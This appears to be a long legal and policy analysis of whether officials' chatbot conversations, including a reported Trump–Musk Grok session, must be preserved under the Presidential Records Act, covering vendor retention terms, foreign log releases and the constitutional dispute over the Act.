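The word "necessarily" allows a stricter reading. Under the guidance, material may also be appropriate for preservation even if the agency has no policy for keeping it, and *Armstrong* rules out using the phrase "appropriate for preservation" to exempt whole classes of documents. An agency that let employees make policy through personal ChatGPT accounts and kept none of the exchanges would be relying on the weakest part of the guidance.

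None of this binds the White House, because the National Archives limits the guidance to records covered by the Federal Records Act. *Records management guidelines*, the General Services Administration's advice on presidential transitions, lists the offices that create presidential rather than federal records, including the White House Office, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Council of Economic Advisers.

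The Presidential Records Act has no requirement that the material be preserved or "appropriate for preservation", so later use does not decide the matter. The same exchange can therefore have a different status in the White House than at the Pentagon:

| Exchange about official work | At an agency, under the National Archives guidance | In the White House, under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A research question whose answer nobody uses or saves outside the chatbot | Likely not a record | A presidential record if a log exists |
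| A prompt and answer saved to an office system and circulated | Likely a record | A presidential record |
| A saved draft that leads to a final version | If a record, the agency may destroy it once the final version exists | A presidential record, which needs the Archivist's written views before disposal |

Raskin and Garcia's broad reading is thus easier to defend for presidential records than for agency records. The White House could still adopt the National Archives' view of what "received" means, since the Presidential Records Act uses the same word. That would help it argue that outputs in a vendor's files aren't covered, but it would help much less with prompts, because a person who types a question has created it whether or not anyone saves the reply.

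Even for agencies, the guidance does not specify whether a saved answer must keep its prompt, timestamp or model version, details a court would have to ask about under *Armstrong*. It lists research, summarizing, drafting, meeting notes and revision as uses but does not mention agents that carry out tasks for an official over hours or days. An agency unsure about a particular exchange can ask the National Archives for advice.

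### Logs released in Britain and Washington State

Other governments have already released chatbot logs under laws that give the public a right to request official information. Those laws mainly govern access to what an authority holds, while the Presidential Records Act requires preservation and postpones access. The releases are still useful evidence of whether officials can treat a chat as an official document and how hard it is to separate the private parts.

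On 14 January 2025, someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, the minister who ran the department. Kyle had said publicly that he used the chatbot in his job. The requester argued that it should not matter if the account was Kyle's own.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted that it held some of the material but refused to release the export. In its reply, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), it explained that OpenAI supplies a readable file of the conversations, a metadata file and any attachments. Kyle's history mixed personal and official exchanges. Converting the metadata into readable form and picking out the official part would have exceeded the £600 cost limit for a request, equivalent to 24 hours of work. Officials suggested the requester instead ask for a plain-text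 copy of the official exchanges, which they could take from the readable file within the limit.

That request succeeded on 11 March. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics.

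Kyle's case supports Raskin and Garcia on two points. The department treated prompts and answers together as official information, and it did so for an account that also held his private conversations. But the department itself decided which conversations were official, and the published text has no dates, model versions or attachments. That text was enough to answer the request but, like the printout in *Armstrong*, would not be enough to replace the original.

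In May 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office made the general rule explicit. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says that if staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the output are subject to the freedom of information law. If a tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. The regulator also tells authorities to move official material into their own records systems and set retention periods for it. Its position on chats left with a vendor is firmer than the one the National Archives took three months later.

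The logs from Washington State are much more extensive. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes how two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities and received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, while Seattle and others were still sending records in installments when the article appeared.

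Most of the logs showed routine work, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. Some, however, contained information that the finished documents did not. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had sent the state a letter supporting the Lummi Nation's application for a grant to hire a crime victims coordinator. The log showed that an assistant gave ChatGPT the grant documents and asked it to write the letter. About half the sentences in the final version matched its output wholly or in part. In Everett, a letter from the mayor urging a congressman to sponsor a bill on police drones came entirely from a three-sentence prompt.

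Records officers withheld parts of the logs under existing exemptions, without needing a new category for AI. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, reports that they blacked out details from personnel files, a detective's chats about an open case, and computer code for tracking homeless encampments, which could have exposed the city to hackers if released.

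The requests produced no chats from elected officials. Lund told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude as mayor without logging in, so the chats were not saved. She described the work as "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in. She may be right that the chats had little lasting value, but nobody can check without the logs. The White House could likewise lose the Grok session without anyone deciding to delete it.

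Washington State's law is broad enough that such disputes rarely depend on the technology. It covers writings about government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* cites *Belenski v. Jefferson County*, a 2015 case in which a court held that automatically generated logs of internet access were public records. King County, which includes Seattle, tells its staff that prompts and results about county business are both public records, and that their content and function determine how long to keep them. The county's guidance is close to Raskin and Garcia's reading, but it rests on a state statute that does not apply to the White House.

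### Burden and candor

The strongest objection to keeping every official exchange is the White House's own argument about texts. In his April 2026 memo, Warrington argues that texting has become more like speaking, and that preserving every text would be an "enormous technological burden" and would discourage advisers from being candid. He tells staff to keep a text only when it is the sole record of a decision or government action, or contains unique information. They need not keep "workplace minutiae" such as a message asking which room a meeting is in.

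The argument also applies to chatbots, though Warrington doesn't make it. People use them to try out bad ideas and ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. The Washington logs show that the worry about candor is reasonable. One Bellingham employee confided in ChatGPT about having trouble persuading the city to fund climate action. Another city employee asked for arguments against a boss's political opponent, and someone wanted help declining a birthday invitation. Employees who see such exchanges released may ask fewer questions or switch to an account their employer can't search.

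Storage is the weaker part of the objection. A typed chat is already text, and most products save it unless the user chooses otherwise. The White House also says it captures far larger volumes of other material. An official quoted by The Washington Times (2026) described a "continuous archiving system" that keeps every email, and said texts are captured automatically on phones where staff have permission to send them. Another told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that staff can install an approved version of Signal that saves messages. Chats on a White House system should be no harder to archive than this material, but chats on a consumer account would be, which is a reason to keep official work off such accounts.

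Sorting the records would take the most work. A British department estimated that separating one minister's export would take more than 24 hours, and a White House with hundreds of regular users would have far more to review. But it could capture official accounts in full and review them later, as the National Archives suggested for Signal. The British department also found that sorting took much less work once it used the readable file.

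Retention schedules, which set how long an agency must keep each type of record, can then separate trivial records from substantive ones. The National Archives' AI guidance lets agencies destroy transitory records, which are needed for less than 180 days and not required for legal or financial reasons, as soon as they have no use for them. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create a later record. The *Armstrong* judges responded similarly to the complaint that agencies would have to save "every scrap of paper", writing that not every scribble is a record and that agencies can discard incidental records with the Archivist's approval.

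The category for intermediary records could let officials discard too much. Under such a rule, Bellingham could have destroyed the prompt and draft of the Lummi letter as soon as the mayor signed it. That may be an acceptable loss for a routine letter, but historians may learn more about a decision to use force from the questions officials asked while making it than from the final memo.

A more basic problem with Warrington's approach is that it lets staff decide what survives, with no neutral check. The judges in *Armstrong*, quoting an earlier case, noted that agencies have a "built-in incentive" to dispose of records of their mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* reports that in May 2026 a federal judge, John D. Bates, found that the memo's treatment of messages on personal devices likely falls short of the Act. He said the Act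 does not permit "discretionary deletion or piecemeal preservation".

The argument that disclosure discourages candor is also weaker for a President than for a city employee. A chatbot log in Bellingham can become public while the employee who wrote it still works there, whereas presidential records stay closed for years after the term ends. A President might still hesitate to ask a chatbot a foolish question if he knew a historian would eventually read it, but the same is true of his notes to aides.

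The agency schedules do not apply to the White House, which would have to use the Act's slower disposal procedure. According to GSA, the Archivist must sometimes notify Congress of a proposed disposal, and the President must then wait at least 60 legislative days. The White House could still use the agencies' tests to decide what to propose. Under those tests, an aide's request to shorten a meeting invitation would qualify for disposal, but a President's question about the consequences of seizing a foreign leader would not if it helped to form the policy, however casually he asked it.

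## Capturing and keeping the exchange

When an official chat is a presidential record, someone has to save a complete copy in a system the White House controls and keep it there until the term ends in January 2029. Suitable software on a White House computer could do this automatically. If the chat takes place in a consumer app, saving it depends on the user and on how long the company keeps its own copy.

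### What section 2203 requires

Under 44 U.S.C. § 2203(a), the President must preserve his records through "records management controls and other necessary actions". Congress named no software and set no deadline, so each White House can choose its own method. A workable method for chatbots would be to approve certain products for official work, capture every conversation on them, and give staff a way to copy in chats held elsewhere. Someone would then separate official exchanges from personal ones.

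The White House can't rely on the chatbot company alone to keep the log. Section 2202 reserves to the United States ownership, "possession, and control" of presidential records, and in practice the government has neither possession nor control when the only copy is in someone's consumer account.

The Act's procedure for discarding worthless records depends on the Archivist's written views. If the Archivist does not intend to involve Congress, the President may discard them. If the Archivist thinks the records may be of special interest to Congress, or that consulting it would serve the public interest, the Archivist must ask four committees for advice. The President must then send the committees his disposal schedule at least 60 days before he acts. Only days when Congress is in continuous session count, and the count pauses when either chamber adjourns for more than three days to a fixed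 date, so the wait can last much longer than two months.

Neither the Archivist nor the committees can veto the disposal. Judge John D. Bates explains in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) that the President may destroy the material after the 60 days. The delay gives Congress time to object or to pass a law protecting the records.

If the White House lets a company delete an official chat on schedule, the record disappears without any of these steps. A President who knows that an app erases its conversations, and uses it for official work without making a copy, has not taken the steps "necessary" to preserve them, though the White House could argue that the company did the deleting and that the President disposed of nothing. At a hearing on 13 May 2026, government lawyers could not assure Bates that Trump would notify the Archivist before disposing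 of presidential records.

### Whether the 20-day rule covers a chatbot

Section 2209, which covers non-official messaging accounts, requires a complete copy to reach an official account within 20 days. An employee who intentionally breaks the rule can face discipline, but the section provides no penalty for the President.

An email sender can comply by copying an official address on the message. Chatbots generally don't offer a way to copy an address, so in practice a user would have to export the conversation and forward it to one within the 20 days.

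The main obstacle to applying the rule is the phrase "between individuals" in the definition of "electronic messages", since an aide using ChatGPT alone is communicating with software. Bates refused the government's request to read an exception for trivial texts into section 2209 because the plain words contain none. A judge who held Raskin and Garcia to the same standard would have to give effect to "between individuals".

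The text could still cover some chatbot sessions. It restricts the use of an account, defined as "any account that sends electronic messages", and does not require the record itself to be a message. Grok runs in its own app and also inside X, Musk's social network, where users can send each other private messages. If Trump questioned Grok through a personal X account, he arguably created a presidential record using a messaging account. The same question in the standalone Grok app would fall outside the rule if the account he used there could not message other people.

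That would be a strange distinction, and a court might well decide that Congress meant to cover only the messages. The argument does help Raskin and Garcia in one way, because the account need not belong to the President. Section 2209 refers to "a non-official electronic message account", so Musk's account could qualify if Trump used it or dictated the questions.

The rule applies more clearly when someone shares a chat. If an aide uses her own phone to text Grok's answer to a colleague, she has sent a message between individuals and has 20 days to forward it to an official account. But a complete copy of that text would contain only what she sent, which might not include the prompt.

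Section 2209 probably does not cover a session in a standalone chatbot app. The duty in section 2203(a) still applies, because it covers presidential records of every kind, and it has no 20-day grace period. The White House must therefore copy a chat before the existing copy disappears, which could mean the same afternoon if the app doesn't save it. A breach of section 2203(a) is harder to prove than a missed 20-day deadline, because the President can reply that the Act leaves the method of preserving records to him.

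### The 2017 memo and its replacement

The White House Counsel turns these provisions into office rules for White House staff to follow. *Presidential Records Act Obligations* (Passantino, Gast and Schultz, 2017), a memo sent through Don McGahn, then White House Counsel, set out the rules for Trump's first term. Staff had to use official email for all work-related communication except in emergencies. They needed the Counsel's approval before using instant messaging, social networks "or other internet-based means of electronic communication" for official business.

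Anyone who did "generate or receive" a presidential record on such a platform had to send it to their official email "via a screenshot or other means". For private email, the memo set the statutory 20-day limit and required the sender to then delete the original. It applied the same rules to other forms of electronic communication. It warned that an employee who intentionally failed to comply could face administrative or even criminal penalties.

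The McGahn memo predates ChatGPT by more than five years, but its wording fits chatbots better than section 2209's does. An aide who questions a chatbot on a website generates and receives text over the internet, and the memo does not require a second person. An aide could still argue that talking to software is not "communication", though a cautious one would ask for approval first.

The instructions for preserving a chat are weaker. A screenshot shows only what fits on the screen, so a session lasting hours could take dozens. Like the printouts in *Armstrong*, screenshots may also leave out details that the electronic version keeps. An aide who took screenshots and then deleted the chat as instructed would destroy the better copy. An export avoids most of this problem, and Grok's consumer settings include an export option.

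Passantino and colleagues also told staff that the Act does not cover notes and drafts that nobody circulates, unless the author made or saved them to document the administration's work. An aide could easily assume that a private exchange with a chatbot falls in that category. The Act contains no such exception, so anyone who relied on the memo could discard records that it protects.

Warrington's April 2026 memo is looser. He tells staff to keep only texts that have no equivalent elsewhere, but also encourages them to write up the contents of those texts in an email or memo. Bates saw that these instructions undermine each other. Once someone writes up the unique information in a text, the text is no longer unique and staff may delete it, so "almost no texts would ever be preserved". An aide who applied the same approach to a chatbot would lose the question and keep only a memo summarizing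 the answer.

Warrington is less clear about other electronic records. Polantz and Sneed write in *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies* that his guidance dealt only with email and texts. That slightly overstates the gap, because he also promises to preserve "any electronic records saved" and tells staff to save what they create or edit on a White House laptop or network. But the promise covers only saved records, and he gives no instructions for a conversation that exists only on a company's website. He also tells staff to avoid personal devices "whenever possible", which implies that they will sometimes use them.

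The memo also lets offices keep their older policies. Jason Baron told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an office "free to retain" a policy is also free to drop it. Sneed notes in *White House tells court it's preserving presidential records* that Warrington left out Trump's and Vice President JD Vance's own records and laid out no plan for handing White House documents to the National Archives.

Warrington's memo governed staff for less than eight weeks. On 25 May, after Bates issued an injunction, an email on behalf of the White House Counsel told all EOP staff that the memo "does not apply" and attached the McGahn memo as guidance, according to the Trump administration's *Notice of Compliance* (2026). When Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump, staff were therefore using rules from February 2017, unless the White House had privately sent newer instructions.

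### What White House systems capture automatically

Automatic archiving would make many of these instructions unnecessary. Robert Eisenhauer, the White House's director of information technology, described the system in a declaration to Bates's court. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the system keeps emails, authorized texts, and every electronic file that staff create on it. It also stores Signal messages, even those set to disappear. Government phones come without text messaging or Apple's iMessage by default.

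Eisenhauer had described a stricter arrangement eight months earlier, in a case about Musk's records from the Department of Government Efficiency. The First Amendment Coalition's *Plaintiff's Motion to Compel* (2025) quotes his September 2025 declaration that White House phones did not allow "written communications other than email". He added that there was no exception for Musk's government phone and that the retention setting for every EOP employee was permanent. The First Amendment Coalition replied that White House officials were well known to use Signal, and that if Musk's government phone could not send messages, he had probably been using another phone for work.

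Both sides may be right, because a system can archive a government phone perfectly while the important conversation takes place on a private phone. Bates likewise pointed out that Eisenhauer's later declaration did not address texts on personal phones at all. The Daily Signal's *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* reports a similar assurance from the White House that nobody can delete emails or documents "from the White House system". That assurance does not address personal phones either.

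A chatbot conversation in a browser on a White House laptop does not fit any of the categories Eisenhauer listed. It is neither an email nor a text, and it becomes a file on the White House system only if the aide downloads it or pastes it into a document. Until then, the full text is on the company's servers. Some employers run software that records what staff type into websites, and the White House may too, but Eisenhauer did not describe any such software in the statements reported by the court and The Washington Times. An aide's ChatGPT conversation could therefore be missing from an archive that keeps everything else she writes.

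White House systems would almost certainly not capture a chat on a personal phone. At the May hearing, the government's lawyers accepted that presidential records the President creates on a personal device would typically have historical value, that Warrington's memo does not cover them, and that White House systems would not automatically preserve them. Polantz and Sneed report that a Justice Department lawyer told the court the "lion's share" of records was safe because staff work on government phones and largely handle the President's own records. That argument applies to a letter an aide types for Trump, but it hardly applies to questions he puts to Grok himself with Musk beside him.

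Trump may already be using other apps that the archive does not capture. American Oversight's *Demanding Answers on Trump’s Apparent Use of Auto-Deleting, Signal-Like Messaging App* (2026) describes screenshots he posted of messages from foreign leaders. The screenshots suggested that he was using an app with disappearing messages, but they don't show whether anyone had copied the messages. The group, which is also a plaintiff before Bates, asked Warrington to confirm that the White House was preserving them.

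The President's staff can still fill some of these gaps. Bates noted that when Trump passes a record he created to his aides, they have their own duty to preserve it. If he sent Grok's forecast to anyone on his staff, that person should have kept it, even if Trump did not.

### How long the companies keep a chat

If the White House made no copy, the log's survival depends on the vendor's terms. Grok's operator was called xAI when the reported session took place and SpaceXAI by July 2026. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated the day before the letter, gives the operator's name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

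According to xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025), Grok keeps a logged-in user's conversations for as long as the user wants them. xAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. The same limit applies to Private Chat conversations, which don't appear in the user's history. People who don't log in have no saved history after the session, though xAI may keep the content anonymously. The company makes exceptions for safety, security and legal reasons. X's separate terms apply to Grok inside X.

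The 30-day limit remained in place through later revisions of the consumer terms until at least spring 2026. ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the limit from the privacy policy of 5 May 2026 in its record *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*. It also lists a version of that policy dated 11 October 2026.

Logs from business accounts can be deleted sooner. ConductAtlas' *User Content Deleted Within 30 Days* quotes a Grok clause under which the company automatically deletes content no later than 30 days after a session ends, subject to exceptions. SpaceXSI's *Security* gives the same period for software that connects to Grok directly, with an option to keep nothing. Companies like these terms because they protect confidential data. If the White House bought the business product on standard terms, it would need to save its own copy of every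 conversation within 30 days.

OpenAI keeps consumer ChatGPT chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them. It saves Enterprise chats indefinitely by default, but the customer can set a retention period of 90 days or more. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* describes automatic deletion within 30 days for business customers of Claude, unless they agree to different terms. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic later began keeping conversations with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, even for customers with zero-retention contracts.

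| Account | If nobody deletes the chat | If the user deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok consumer, logged in | Kept | Gone within 30 days |
| Grok consumer, Private Chat | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days |
| Grok business | Gone within 30 days of the session | Gone within 30 days of the session |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro | Kept | Gone within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Kept, unless the customer sets a limit of 90 days or more | Depends on the customer's settings |
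| Claude business, standard terms | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days |

A government contract could replace any of these default terms. The exceptions for legal reasons let a company keep a chat that its user has tried to erase. But Raskin and Garcia's letter is addressed to Trump and contains no order to the company.

xAI also tells its users, "You own the Inputs and Outputs." That settles matters between xAI and the account holder, but it can't override the government's ownership under section 2202.

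### A timeline from an assumed session on 15 December 2025

Nobody has published the exact day of the Grok session, only the month. The dates below are based on the assumptions that it took place on 15 December 2025 and that xAI's May 2025 terms still applied.

| Date | Days after the session | Event | Effect on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | 0 | Assumed session | The duty to preserve begins |
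| 3 January 2026 | 19 | American forces capture Maduro | The forecast gains obvious historical value |
| 4 January 2026 | 20 | Section 2209 deadline, if it applies | Someone should have forwarded a complete copy |
| 14 January 2026 | 30 | End of xAI's deletion window | A Private Chat, or a chat the user deleted the same day, is gone |
| 2 April 2026 | 108 | Warrington's memo | Looser rules for staff, none for Trump |
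| 26 May 2026 | 162 | Injunction takes effect | Staff must again follow the Act |
| 13 July 2026 | 210 | Musk promises to delete uploaded user data | A saved chat might be included |
| 1 October 2026 | 290 | TIME reports the session | The account holder learns that the chat is news |
| 28 October 2026 | 317 | Raskin and Garcia's letter | Trump has written notice |

If Trump or Musk used Private Chat, xAI's copy was probably gone by 14 January, eleven weeks before Warrington wrote his memo. The injunction would have come more than four months too late to preserve it, and the letter more than nine. If the session took place on any other day in December, the deletion window would have ended between 31 December and 30 January, still before all three.

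A loss in December 2025 would also be hard for the White House to defend, because the administration still treated the duty to preserve as binding then. The OLC did not declare the Act unconstitutional until April 2026, and Bates found that the government had complied with it without complaint through the first year of Trump's current term.

If the user was logged in and left the conversation in the history, it may still exist. The main doubt comes from a promise Musk made in July, after a security researcher found that Grok Build, the company's coding assistant, was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. Musk said that "all user data that was uploaded to SpaceXAI before now" would be deleted and that nothing would remain. Read literally, this covers every Grok conversation up to that point, but it more likely covers only the code uploads. Axios presents the promise as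 a response to those uploads, and many people would have noticed if the company had erased every user's chat history. Only the company can confirm what the promise covered.

The chat could also have been lost in the weeks after TIME's report. If the account holder deleted it on 1 October, the company had until 31 October to remove its copy, so the copy would have lasted at most three days after the letter arrived. If the account holder deleted the chat before 28 September, the copy could already have been gone when Raskin and Garcia wrote.

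### How capture fails, and the signs

The White House, or an investigator with access to the accounts, could look for particular signs of each failure:

- **Private or logged-out session.** The device's browsing or app records show that someone used Grok, but the account has no conversation for that day. The mayor of Bellingham, Washington, lost her chats this way by not logging in.
- **Spoken session without a transcript.** Witnesses remember a long conversation, and the history holds no text or only fragments.
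- **Someone else's account.** Trump's accounts and the White House archive contain nothing, while Musk's history contains questions that only a President would be likely to ask.
- **Browser chat on a White House computer.** The archive has the aide's emails and finished memo from that day, but the conversation behind them is only in her ChatGPT account.
- **Automatic deletion on a business account.** The oldest surviving chat is always about 30 or 90 days old, whatever the date of the search.
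- **Screenshots in place of the original.** The archive holds images that break off in the middle of an answer, with no times or attachments, and the account no longer has the chat.
- **A summary in place of the exchange.** A memo refers to what a chatbot predicted, and nobody can produce the prompt.
- **Deliberate deletion.** The account has conversations from before and after the session but none from the day itself.

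If the user has other chats in the account, a gap on 15 December could mean either that Trump or Musk had switched on Private Chat or that somebody deleted the conversation ten months later. The company may be able to tell which happened if it logs deletion requests and keeps those logs longer than the chats.

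## Checking whether the Act still binds the White House

A missing chat log is evidence of a breach only if someone had a legal duty to keep it. Raskin and Garcia treat that duty as settled, but the administration says it never existed. Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser explained the administration's reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), an opinion dated 1 April.

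Judge John D. Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed. On 20 May, in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), he found the Act probably constitutional and ordered most of the White House to obey it while the lawsuit continues. The government appealed. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 16 October, twelve days before the letter's date, and had not ruled by early December.

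The outcome affects the Grok session even though the session came first. A statute that Congress had no power to pass never bound anyone, so if OLC is right, Trump had no duty under the Act in December 2025 and the record of the session was his to keep or destroy. If the Act is valid, it bound him then and still does, because OLC's advice can't suspend a law.

### Two centuries of private ownership

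Gaiser starts from the undisputed rule that every federal law must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, expressly or by implication. He adds that Congress bears a heavier burden when it legislates about the President, and he cites history as evidence that Congress never had power over presidential papers.

In 1792 a House committee asked George Washington for documents about military campaigns against Indian tribes. His Cabinet agreed that he could withhold documents when the public good required it. After Thomas Jefferson negotiated with the committee, it narrowed its request and Washington complied. OLC lists similar disputes under many later Presidents. In the nineteenth century Congress often paid large sums for the files that outgoing Presidents had taken home. OLC concludes that two centuries of bargaining settled the constitutional question and that Congress must negotiate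 for a President's papers.

Most of these disputes are about Congress getting documents from a sitting President, which the Act doesn't affect. Washington refused to give Congress documents while he was in office, and a President can still do that, because the Act requires him to keep his records but gives Congress no right to see them during his term. The Presidents who took their papers home are better evidence for OLC, because the Act ended that practice.

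Christopher Fonzone, who headed OLC under President Joe Biden, answers the historical argument in Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*. He points out that the historical record also includes nearly half a century of Presidents taking steps to comply with the Act. Early Presidents had few staff and governed mainly through Cabinet departments, and many of the most prominent White House offices date only from Franklin Roosevelt's time or just after the Second World War. Even if custom protected the President's own papers, it would have little bearing on a chatbot log belonging to an aide at the National Security Council.

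Gaiser responds for OLC that earlier Presidents may have complied with the Act to avoid a fight, and that they could not waive a protection that belongs to the office. But the same reasoning undercuts his use of the history before 1974. Bates observes that Congress can't surrender its powers either, so its failure to claim presidential papers in that period does not prove that it had no right to them.

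### The powers OLC considers

OLC focuses mostly on Congress's power to investigate, which the Constitution doesn't mention but the Supreme Court treats as part of the power to legislate. OLC relies on *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over House subpoenas for Trump's personal financial records. In that case, the Court told the lower courts to weigh Congress's legislative purpose, whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, how broad its demand was, and how much the demand burdened the President.

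In OLC's view, the Act fails every part of that test. Congress did not identify any bill in 1978 that it needed presidential papers to write, and agency files would usually contain what it needed. The Act covers nearly all official presidential papers, and Gaiser calls it a sledgehammer, compared with the scalpel of negotiating over particular documents. Complying with the Act also takes up the time of the President's lawyers.

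Fonzone replies that *Mazars* was about a specific demand for information, and that a law meant to last for decades could never list every future use of the records. The Congressional Research Service points out that only one provision of the Act deals with access for congressional committees, and that it applies after a President has left office. A committee must use a subpoena, show that it needs the records and cannot get them elsewhere, and contend with any claim of privilege. OLC has some support here, because the 1974 law on Nixon's papers gave Congress no special access. But most of the Act governs how the executive branch keeps its own records.

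*OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act is Not Worth a Fig Leaf*, a post on the legal blog Point of Order, cites law professor Jonathan Shaub to explain OLC's emphasis. Over decades, OLC has written many opinions restricting congressional investigations, and it could reuse them by treating the Act as a kind of investigation.

OLC next considers whether Congress can require documents to be preserved now in case it wants to investigate later. Gaiser says that theory depends on too many guesses. Congress would have to open a valid investigation, the President's papers would have to matter to it, and the President would have to destroy them before Congress could stop him. Courts normally presume that officials act properly, but Gaiser says the Act presumes the opposite about Presidents.

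Fonzone answers that the presumption is a rule for judges and does not limit what Congress can legislate on. He adds that if Congress has to wait for evidence of destruction, it will probably act too late. If Trump or Musk used Private Chat for the Grok session, for example, no subpoena prompted by TIME's report could have saved the log.

OLC concludes that Congress may preserve records to help it legislate, but not solely so that Americans can understand their history. Fonzone is therefore less fair when he writes that OLC never considers the second purpose.

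OLC is willing to assume that Congress can regulate the files of departments it created. Gaiser argues that the presidency is different because the Constitution created it. A 1789 law dealt with the papers of the Treasury and War departments but not the President's. OLC extends the same protection to the President's immediate advisers, whom it calls his "alter ego", so in its view Congress has no more power over an adviser's prompts than over Trump's.

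OLC also spends several pages rejecting the argument that Congress can regulate what staff write on White House computers because it pays for the computers. Gaiser replies that paying for another branch doesn't give Congress the right to control it. He may be right, but the Act's main defenders, Bates, Fonzone and the Congressional Research Service, all rely on other powers.

OLC gives one of those powers, the Necessary and Proper Clause, less than a page of its own. The clause lets Congress pass laws to carry out its own powers and "all other Powers" that the Constitution gives the government or its officers. In 2020 OLC used it to defend the Logan Act, which makes it a crime for private citizens to conduct unauthorized diplomacy, because that law protects a presidential power from outsiders. Gaiser says the Presidential Records Act restrains the President instead of helping him.

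Bates cites *Ex parte Curtis*, an 1882 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on executive branch employees asking each other for political contributions or giving them to each other. The law restrained those employees, but the Court upheld it because it promoted integrity and efficiency. A records law can also burden one President while helping the next, who may need to know what his predecessor decided and why. OLC replies that Congress can't claim to care more about the presidency's interests than the President does.

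*Curtis* was about employees, so it supports regulating aides more directly than it supports regulating Trump. Bates also overstates OLC's silence when he writes that its opinion mentions neither this source of power nor Congress's power over federal property. The opinion briefly discusses this source of power but doesn't mention the property power.

### The Property Clause

Article IV of the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the "Territory or other Property belonging to the United States". If a President's official papers belong to the government, Congress can decide how the White House must keep them. The Congressional Research Service suggests this clause may be Congress's strongest source of authority, and Fonzone puts it first, but OLC's 52-page opinion doesn't address it.

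In Bates's court, the Justice Department's lawyers had to fill the gap. They argued in their briefs that "other Property" means something like land, because the phrase follows "Territory". Bates replied that the Supreme Court had already applied the clause to electricity and to wild animals on federal land. The lawyers also argued that nobody at the founding would have expected presidential papers to become federal property. Bates answered that the ordinary meaning of the words matters more than the framers' expectations, and that dictionaries of the period defined property to include goods as well as land.

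Their better argument was that the clause covers only what the United States already owns, so Congress could not use it to turn presidential papers, which began as private property, into federal property. Bates replied that the government has a latent interest in whatever its officers produce at work. For example, federal employees can't copyright what they write on the job, and the Justice Department conceded that agency records are government property. In 1978 Congress asserted that interest in the papers of future Presidents, before those papers existed.

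This is probably the most vulnerable step in Bates's reasoning, because it is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's earlier ruling that Nixon owned his papers when Congress took them. Bates answers that the 1978 Act, unlike the law on Nixon's papers, changed the rule in advance. The Congressional Research Service says only that the clause may support the Act if the papers are now government property.

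Bates's fallback argument is that Congress could take the papers for public use and pay for them. Gaiser already disputes this in an OLC footnote, writing that the Act provides no compensation and that using eminent domain against a President would itself raise serious constitutional questions.

A chatbot log is a harder case for government ownership than a memo. A prompt that Trump writes for official purposes is his work product, as a memo would be, but the output comes from a private company's software, and a session on Musk's phone may not have involved any government equipment. Bates's discussion of work product is about what officials create. Fonzone quotes OLC's 1978 testimony to Congress, which would cover the output because it extends government ownership to records that a President receives in the course of his duties. For outputs in a private account, the Necessary and Proper Clause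 is a safer basis because it doesn't depend on who first owned the log.

### The justices' papers

OLC compares the presidency with the Supreme Court. If Congress could regulate the President's papers because it funds the presidency, Gaiser writes, it could also pass a "Judicial Records Act" requiring the justices to preserve or create records of their work. Congress has never tried to regulate the records of sitting justices, and he thinks such a law would invade the Court's independence.

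The comparison is strongest against the argument from money, which the Act's defenders don't use, but it also challenges the Property Clause argument. If the government has a latent interest in everything its officers write at work, it seems to have one in a justice's draft opinion. Bates writes "Perhaps" in answer to whether Congress could then regulate the Supreme Court's records. He explains that a judge would have to consider different interests, including the justices' life tenure and the effect of disclosure on the parties' right to a fair process. Fonzone calls the comparison more rhetorical than analytical, and doubts that Congress would be powerless if it learned that justices were destroying important historical documents.

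Neither reply settles how far the property argument extends. A commission that Congress set up in the 1970s to study officials' records favored public ownership of the work papers of all public officials, including Presidents and members of Congress. The Act applied that principle to Presidents and Vice Presidents but not to members of Congress. OLC's comparison fairly shows how widely the principle could apply, but it doesn't show that Congress was wrong to apply it to Presidents.

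### What the Supreme Court decided in 1977

The closest precedent is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the 1974 law under which the government seized Nixon's tapes and papers. Nixon argued that the law violated the separation of powers and executive privilege, a President's right to keep some communications confidential. The Court asked whether the law prevented the executive branch from carrying out its constitutional functions and, if so, whether an overriding need justified the interference.

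The Court found little interference because archivists in the executive branch would screen the material and privilege could still prevent its release. It also accepted Congress's reasons for acting, which were that later Presidents need records of past decisions and that the old reliance on each President's goodwill had been "hit-or-miss".

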